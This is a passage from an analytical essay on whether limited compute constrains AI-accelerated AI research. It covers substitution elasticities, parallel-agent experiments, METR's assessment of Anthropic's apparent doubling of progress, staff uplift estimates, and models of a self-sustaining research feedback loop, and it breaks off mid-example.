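| Compute | Falls to a tenth | Rises 100 times | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | Rises 10 times | Stays the same | 0 |

The laboratory behaves the same way in both rows, but its behaviour looks different depending on what is counted. If we count compute, the laboratory appears eager to replace people with cheaper chips, but if we count experiments, it appears to pay ten times the price because it has no substitute for them.

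We can't tell from the data which count is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute (K) was always a third of training compute (T), based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes K/T, an input to the second version, constant by assumption. They acknowledged that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, though the two figures may partly reflect different definitions of an experiment. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

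The other data are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from the range where a few times more labour would be enough to the range where thousands of times more would be needed.

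Managers' beliefs also changed during the decade. After the scaling-law papers, companies would probably have bought much more compute per employee even at constant prices, and the first regression would count some of that increase as an effect of cheaper chips. That regression has somewhat better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. The two estimates mostly reflect a disagreement about whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

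### Do experiments have to be large?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that they won't. He starts with the opposing case. Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. They can design better experiments, but only up to a point, after which each new idea takes more compute to find. Economists can estimate the size of this effect using data from other industries. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Applied to AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute, that would mean unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold.

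Davidson considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited, extremely able researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and improve every program it uses. A washing-machine factory, by contrast, can't learn much from a tiny copy of its production line. The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and where workers became more numerous but not smarter. Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least thirtyfold. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has experience of a laboratory like the one he describes.

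The two invented training recipes from the discussion of scaling show how careful work can replace some computing power. A team that picks whichever recipe has the lower error needs the 100-unit runs to see recipe A overtake B. If the team compares the trends instead, it can see after 10 units that A's error is falling faster, and predict the crossing with a tenth of the testing compute. This fails if random variation between runs is larger than the small difference between the trends.

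In the second model, the careful team has raised x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, while Davidson expects good researchers to keep raising it, and this difference accounts for much of the dispute.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how much compute good judgement can save. People and AI models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation. The best human experts needed about 7 percent of the compute that OpenAI's o1 used to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Making the earlier Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent, although the interval for the efficiency gain included zero.

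Judgement can replace a lot of compute on small problems with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, efficiency fell by about half. None of the solutions they classified, from people or AI, contained a newly invented component. The experiments didn't test whether a solution would still work in a model thousands of times larger.

That last gap is the strongest reason for large experiments, because some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small tests. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that people may often come up with such ideas in small experiments. Without larger ones, though, they may not know which ideas to keep.

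Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the view that research needs labour and compute in strictly fixed proportions, but weaker evidence that labour made up for the lost experiments, because measured efficiency can rise just from training larger Transformers, with few new ideas.

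Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. That helps a lot if researchers can learn from models of that ability, but much less if they have to test on the newest and largest ones.

Davidson concluded that compute would probably not be a serious limit early in a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers, but could well become one later. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without new hardware.

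### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory may be unable to use a sudden increase in researchers. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make everything twice. Two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) He proposes that useful research effort is whichever is smaller:

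useful effort = min(research inputs, capacity to use them in parallel)

The second term covers the tools and organisation that let people or AI agents divide up work, avoid duplicating it and combine the results. It can grow but is finite at any given time. Standard growth models leave it out and allow arbitrarily fast progress if there are enough researchers.

Part of the limit comes from work that has to happen in order. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the last result, a laboratory can run only 52 rounds a year, however many researchers it employs. Choosing each experiment better helps because the laboratory then needs fewer rounds. The savings Jaffe and Sherburn measured were of this kind, since their researchers could run only one experiment at a time.

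The rest of the limit comes from coordination, which AI agents make easier to study. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran many copies of an agent on 12 tasks, such as writing faster programs for chips, and kept the best result. Twenty agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about a hundred. Putting the agents in one large team that shared notes didn't fix these diminishing returns, and scores fell on all four tasks tested when the team grew from 64 to 100. Ten separate teams of ten did 8 to 30 percent better than one team of a hundred on those four tasks.

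Reorganising the same agents raised the limit, as Trammell's account would predict. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that stalled on a programming-contest problem. Agents with a long history had been making smaller and smaller changes, and another 30 attempts per agent improved the best score by less than 2 percent. When the agents discarded their history and restarted from the best solution so far, the same number of attempts improved the score by 4.5 to 9.2 percent, at little more than half the cost.

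Engineering work may be easier to divide. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce an existing document-conversion program. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 51 percent, and 1,024 reached 55 percent. Adding agents helped, but the last eightfold increase added only 4 percentage points.

The limit would probably be less tight for people than it was in these experiments, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But every task in these experiments had an automatic score, which makes it much easier to combine the work of many agents than in open-ended research.

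### Developers with few chips

Chinese AI companies offer a rough natural experiment, because American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

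Effective compute grows an estimated 13.5-fold a year, as calculated earlier, so a seven-month lag is a gap of about 4.6-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and a seven-month lag would therefore have made up a factor of about two by other means. This estimate is rough because the spending figures cover two companies, while the lag refers to the best model from any Chinese developer.

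Skilled researchers could explain part of that factor, but much of it probably comes from imitation. Epoch AI distinguishes original advances from copying other companies' methods and training on their models' outputs.

DeepSeek has shown that researchers can save compute when chips are scarce. Its original advances include a way of storing intermediate results and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. But American companies can adopt published methods too, so these advances don't necessarily help DeepSeek catch up. Most of the biggest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. That could be because such discoveries require large experiments, or because the same companies pay the most for talent. Epoch AI put junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for living costs.

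Copying a method saves the compute that its inventor spent on failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach worked. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But copying still takes experiments, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

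Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, may save the most compute. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and the resulting models may do better on popular tests than on other work. The follower still depends on compute that the leader has already used. If every developer had as few chips as the Chinese companies, there would be no stronger model to learn from. A short lag behind the leaders is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole field could progress with less compute.

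In November 2026 the restrictions tightened. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes an American rule against overseas data centres supplying advanced computing to companies based in China, and reports that DeepSeek had begun rationing its free users. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)

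If Moonshot is right, its researchers can't make up for the loss quickly. But a release also needs a final training run, which takes longer on fewer chips however good the research is. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in releasing models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both changes, so we can't tell from the delays how much the loss of chips alone mattered.

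### What a controlled test would vary

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from this sort of data and should run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve a system. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well. Since that would be expensive with people, they suggest using AI agents instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

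The survey would be cheap but not very informative, because doubling one input has almost the same effect at very different elasticities. An experiment could cover a much wider range, for example by testing teams of 1, 10 and 100 agents, with each team size given 1, 10 and 100 units of experimental compute in turn. If the elasticity is one, going from 10 agents to 100 should multiply progress by the same factor at every level of compute. If it is below one, the extra agents should help less where compute is scarce.

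Every team would need the same amount of calendar time, and the organisers would have to try several ways of coordinating the agents. Otherwise they might blame a shortage of chips for poor results caused by bad coordination. Trammell proposes a similar test, in which growing numbers of agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The training data also matter, because a team that finds cleaner text may appear to have found a better algorithm. Ho and Whitfill want to know how much progress comes from better data.

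The best ideas from the small tests, along with some that had looked mediocre, would then need a trial at much larger scale. Without that step, the experiment would overstate how well labour can replace computing power, because it would count improvements that stop working in larger models and miss those that work only at that scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full-scale test takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

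## Is AI already easing the shortage of research?

Nobody has run such a test on a whole laboratory, but AI companies already use their own models for much of their research. In 2026, Anthropic let staff from the evaluator METR study the effect at the company from August 12 to October 29. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

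### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

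The figure depends a good deal on how one handles the data. Other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models make that harder to believe. However, a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well.

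Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more at the start, in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence includes details about bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would directly help show how much software improved. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

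Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of November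 10, it wrote that it had now met it, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had seen from current models.

### An older method arriving late

A blogger suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024) a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024, but they sped up by about the same amount in late 2025.

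This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, since OpenAI had already sped up during most of METR's baseline period. METR has two other explanations for the lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also allows for causes other than AI in late 2025, but thinks AI has since become the main cause, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. A one-time gain from a better training method should leave Anthropic improving at a steady, faster rate, as it did OpenAI, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. One year of scores is not enough to tell the two apart.

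### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

First, better software is only one source of progress. The other is training compute, which was growing no faster than before, so software had to supply all of the extra progress:

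software speed-up = 1 + (g − 1)/s

where g is the overall speed-up and s is software's usual share of progress. If g is 2 and s is one half, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra put the answer at about 2.5 to 3, then used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

In the second step, researchers need compute as well as labour to improve software, because they have to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally and have an elasticity of substitution of one, so the rate of software progress is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.

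The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, and that hiring and new chips raise effort 1.5-fold a year. The laboratory then gets one doubling a year, indefinitely. If AI pushes it to two doublings a year, effort has to grow 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold a year, and since hiring and chips still supply only 1.5, AI must supply another 1.5-fold increase every year merely to hold the faster pace. After several months of this, Cotra reckoned, the necessary uplift might be about 10 times. (Those growth rates are invented, but the logic is Cotra's.)

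Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to putting researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days of thinking, reading and typing while one day passes outside. This is different from giving every researcher nine colleagues, and Anthropic probably couldn't have got the same effect from any amount of hiring.

The steps are sound given their assumptions, but they magnify any error in the starting figure. With s at one half and labour and compute weighted equally, the first two steps give:

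| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it, so the uplift could be anywhere from under three to 25 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The result also depends on the weight given to compute. If compute counts for two thirds of research, as in Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring, which raises the 7.8 to 22.

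The first step also implies a surprisingly large gain in efficiency. On the earlier figures, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Doubling that pace means effective compute grows 182-fold in a year, and if training compute still grows 4.5-fold, efficiency has to improve about 40-fold. That is possible, but it's a lot to infer from a benchmark index, and the doubling on Anthropic's scale may not mean that effective compute grows twice as fast.

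If Cotra is roughly right, the result is evidence about how well labour can substitute for compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, no amount of labour can more than double the rate of research while compute stays on its old path, so a software speed-up of 2.8 would be impossible. Tom Davidson drew a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He thinks the speed-up rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still start to matter somewhat later. He explicitly assumed that labour had accelerated and compute had not.

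### Did Anthropic also run more experiments?

That assumption may be wrong. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also use more chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to do so. If AI lets researchers come up with ideas and code them several times faster, many of those ideas will go untested unless the company gives them more compute.

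Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by k and the company responds by multiplying experimental compute by k. Progress then speeds up by a factor of k^0.55 × k^0.45 = k. In logarithms, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent includes both, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80 = 44 percent, compute's is 36 percent, and other causes account for the remaining 20 percent. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup, and that this conclusion does not depend on the particular formula.

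Much then depends on how far Anthropic raised experimental compute above its previous trend. For a software speed-up of 2.5, the formula gives:

| Experimental compute, relative to trend | Labour uplift needed | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| No extra | 5.3 times | 80% |
| 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 59% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 44% |

Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, not from a record of its experiments, and the company's accounts give some reason to doubt that it was so large. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill rose about 3.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, in line with the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates. Most of the extra chips for experiments would therefore have had to come from other uses. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42 percent of its budget on research compute and 28 percent on compute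 for customers, so moving every customer chip to research would have increased research compute only 1.7-fold. This makes the middle row of the table closer to an upper limit than the last row, at least up to June. Anthropic signed large new contracts in 2026, so it may have been able to increase research compute further by the autumn.

Part of the disagreement is about what gets the credit. If Anthropic bought more experiments because AI had made them easier to run, one person can credit the chips and another the AI that made them worth buying. But the distinction matters in practice. In the last row, labour and compute grew together, so the speed-up isn't evidence that labour can replace compute, and Davidson's inference fails. That case also implies that limiting experimental compute would slow progress considerably, which is why Tadepalli thinks his argument favours regulation that limits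 it.

Published figures on compute would help answer this question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how companies allocate their compute and how much of their research AI does. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

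### Google DeepMind saw no speed-up, at first

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment by the company.

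So a company can hand most of its coding to AI without visibly changing its rate of progress. This could happen because, as Cotra's third step suggests, some uplift is needed just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Google may also have been limited by something other than coding speed. Or Anthropic's speed-up may owe more to a training method that Google had adopted earlier, as nostalgebraist's account would suggest.

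Seven weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because AI could contribute a lot to each model without making the next one arrive sooner, and the situation may have changed in the meantime. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google has published no new trend to accompany it.

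### What staff report about themselves

Cotra noted that the tenfold figure matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated about a 12-fold uplift from internal models. Earlier reports were lower. A comment in *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic survey of heavy AI users with a median uplift of twofold and a mean above threefold. By March 2026, the median answer was fourfold.

These answers are hard to interpret. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt tried to give the 4x figure a precise meaning. If it's accurate, Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to trade it for technical staff who do four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. He thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful to the company. Employees answering the survey may have had something much looser in mind, such as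 how long today's tasks would have taken by hand. Many of those tasks are done only because AI has made them quick. If someone finishes ten tasks in a day but only three would have been worth doing by hand, AI has not made them ten times as productive in any sense that matters for progress.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

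So the agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak evidence. The rise from 2 to 12 may be more informative, since the same biases probably affected each survey, though not necessarily equally. Greenblatt's own record also suggests some caution about scepticism, since he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Engineering or research?

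Code is easier to count than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. With an elasticity of one between coding and other work,

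researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Coding matters only half as much as everything combined, so eight times the code gives less than three times the output. One might expect the answer to change a lot with the elasticity, but it hardly does:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
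| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding and more on other work. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need AI to have made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will code nearly all day, so the same output implies a much smaller gain per hour. The difference in gain per hour almost offsets the difference in how useful the extra code is, so the overall gain in research is similar in both cases.

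The quality of the code matters more than the elasticity. AI tends to write longer programs than people do. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's uplift falls to about 2. AI may also help most with low-stakes code, and people may write programs that contribute nothing to research because programming has become easy and fun. Taking this into account, Kwa settled on an uplift of around 2.5.

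By Greenblatt's formula, even a multiplier of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of only 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, if experimental compute stayed on its previous trajectory. That fits Anthropic's description in April of the acceleration as well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Engineering help alone can't easily explain Cotra's tenfold uplift. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so Anthropic would need 100 times as much code. Its code output per person was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, but had reached only 8 times by the spring. If AI also made everything else four times faster, 25 times the code would be enough. So either the true uplift is well below 10, or AI now helps a great deal with reading, thinking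 and deciding what to try.

For the laboratory with forty ideas and enough chips to test five, faster coding gets the five tests running sooner, but the other thirty-five ideas still have to wait for chips. Better judgement about which five to test, or a way to learn the same thing from smaller tests, helps directly with the shortage.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal study is the best evidence on this point so far, because its participants only had to choose and interpret experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as a demanding standard, the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the best models had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. If every experiment at a company became 2.3 times as efficient, Greenblatt's formula implies that software would improve about 1.45 times as fast, without extra chips or faster coding.

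A real laboratory would probably gain less, because few of its problems are as small and clearly scored as TasteVal's, and its researchers may know its systems better than recruited experts could. But choosing experiments is a large part of research, and the part that Anthropic said in April had not yet sped up much.

The TasteVal solutions lacked newly invented components, which suggests that AI helps less with coming up with new methods. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made them think it might soon. For now, AI seems to have eased the shortage of engineers a good deal and the shortage of experimental judgement somewhat. If transformative AI depends on an idea as unexpected as belief propagation was, there is little evidence yet that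 AI has brought that idea closer, except by helping people get through more ordinary ideas faster.

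## Could automated research keep speeding itself up?

AI that helps researchers find better methods also helps them build the next AI, which may then help them more. If this effect were strong enough, progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped hiring and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But improvements get harder to find, so even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each generation of AI didn't add enough research to make up for that.

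### How strong the loop has to be

Better methods raise the ability of AI, and more able AI raises the amount of research a company gets done. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop by multiplying the answers to three questions:

- How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow, compared with the research effort that goes into it? This is the return to research.
- How much does research effort rise when AI becomes more able?
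- How much does ability rise when algorithmic efficiency improves?

Research effort here combines staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

Below one, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

For the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues used 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. For the response of ability to efficiency they used 6.5, from the slope that gives about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each tenfold increase in compute. (In natural logarithms, 15 / ln 10 = 6.5.) They had almost no evidence on how research effort responds to ability, so they calculated what it would have to be:

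1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The real figure has probably been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop's strength 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

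If efficiency doubles, ability rises by 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. Each point raises research effort by 9 percent, so effort rises by 48 percent. With a return to research of 1, effort would have to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, so the next doubling takes longer.

The 9 percent may be too high, since it relies on what staff said about themselves and treats an uplift to labour as an uplift to all research. If labour counts for 55 percent of research, as in Greenblatt's formula, the figure falls to about 5 percent. On the other hand, the return to research may be well above 1. Tadepalli lists several published estimates, which change the result a lot:

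| Return to research | Basis | Effort needed per ECI point | Loop's strength at 9 percent a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 19% | 0.47 |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.26 | Computer vision | 12% | 0.71 |
| 1.89 | Language models | 8% | 1.06 |

The estimate for language models would put the loop just over the threshold already, but its range runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

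Cunningham and colleagues also think that improvements in AI now increase research effort more than they used to, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared AI with people on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged that the newest systems were probably approaching the threshold.

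### What a doubled pace implies

Seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That sounds like a loop taking off, but Anthropic was still hiring and buying chips, and a loop below the threshold also speeds up progress in those conditions. Suppose each unit of progress leads to P further units, where P is the loop's strength. Those lead to P² more, and so on, so the total is

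1 + P + P² + … = 1 / (1 − P)

If staff and compute keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at twice its old pace when P = 0.5 and at 2.3 times when P = 0.56. A doubling is therefore roughly what the September calibration predicts, without any self-sustaining acceleration. But progress would also pass through a doubling on its way to a much higher speed. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Without faster growth in staff or chips, it would keep compounding only if the loop's strength were above one, and the doubling alone doesn't show that.

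Davidson still counts METR's finding as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic seems to have got much more research labour from each gain in ability than he had expected. He changed his mind less about compute bottlenecks, which he still thinks could appear later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but wasn't confident. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way".

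### When the easy gains run out

The calculation so far treats the response of research to ability as one steady number. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to expect it to fall. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an AI agent is quicker and cheaper but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left is

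λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, and h and a measure how much picking people and agents have done. Suppose the agent can reach 40 percent of the apples and people have picked none. When a is 1, 75 percent are left. When a is 3, 62 percent are left, and no amount of further picking by agents gets below 60 percent. People then have to continue at their old rate until a better model can reach higher.

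On this view, each new AI model produces a jump in progress, whereas most other accounts of automated research predict a lasting acceleration. In practice the jumps may be hard to tell apart, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine. The LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos got roughly this pattern, although the slope was also steeper afterwards.

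Evidence from early 2026 fits the analogy well. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he didn't think they were groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, two changes contributed by AI each cut the time by about 1 percent. Muon, an optimizer that people developed there, cut it by 21 percent, and several companies have since used it in very large models.

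METR measured diminishing returns in the same contest in July. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Agents' improvements were cheaper at first, but the agents made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Adding a second agent helped less than adding a second person would, because the second agent mostly looked for improvements that the first had already found.

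Models have improved since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. But the loop can sustain itself only if each gain in capability leads to a bigger one. That requires plenty of research improvements just beyond the agents' previous abilities, and nobody knows how many there are.

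### Temporary spurts

A loop can also pass the threshold and then drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that are both necessary, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process costs 50 units of compute and AI can improve only the second:

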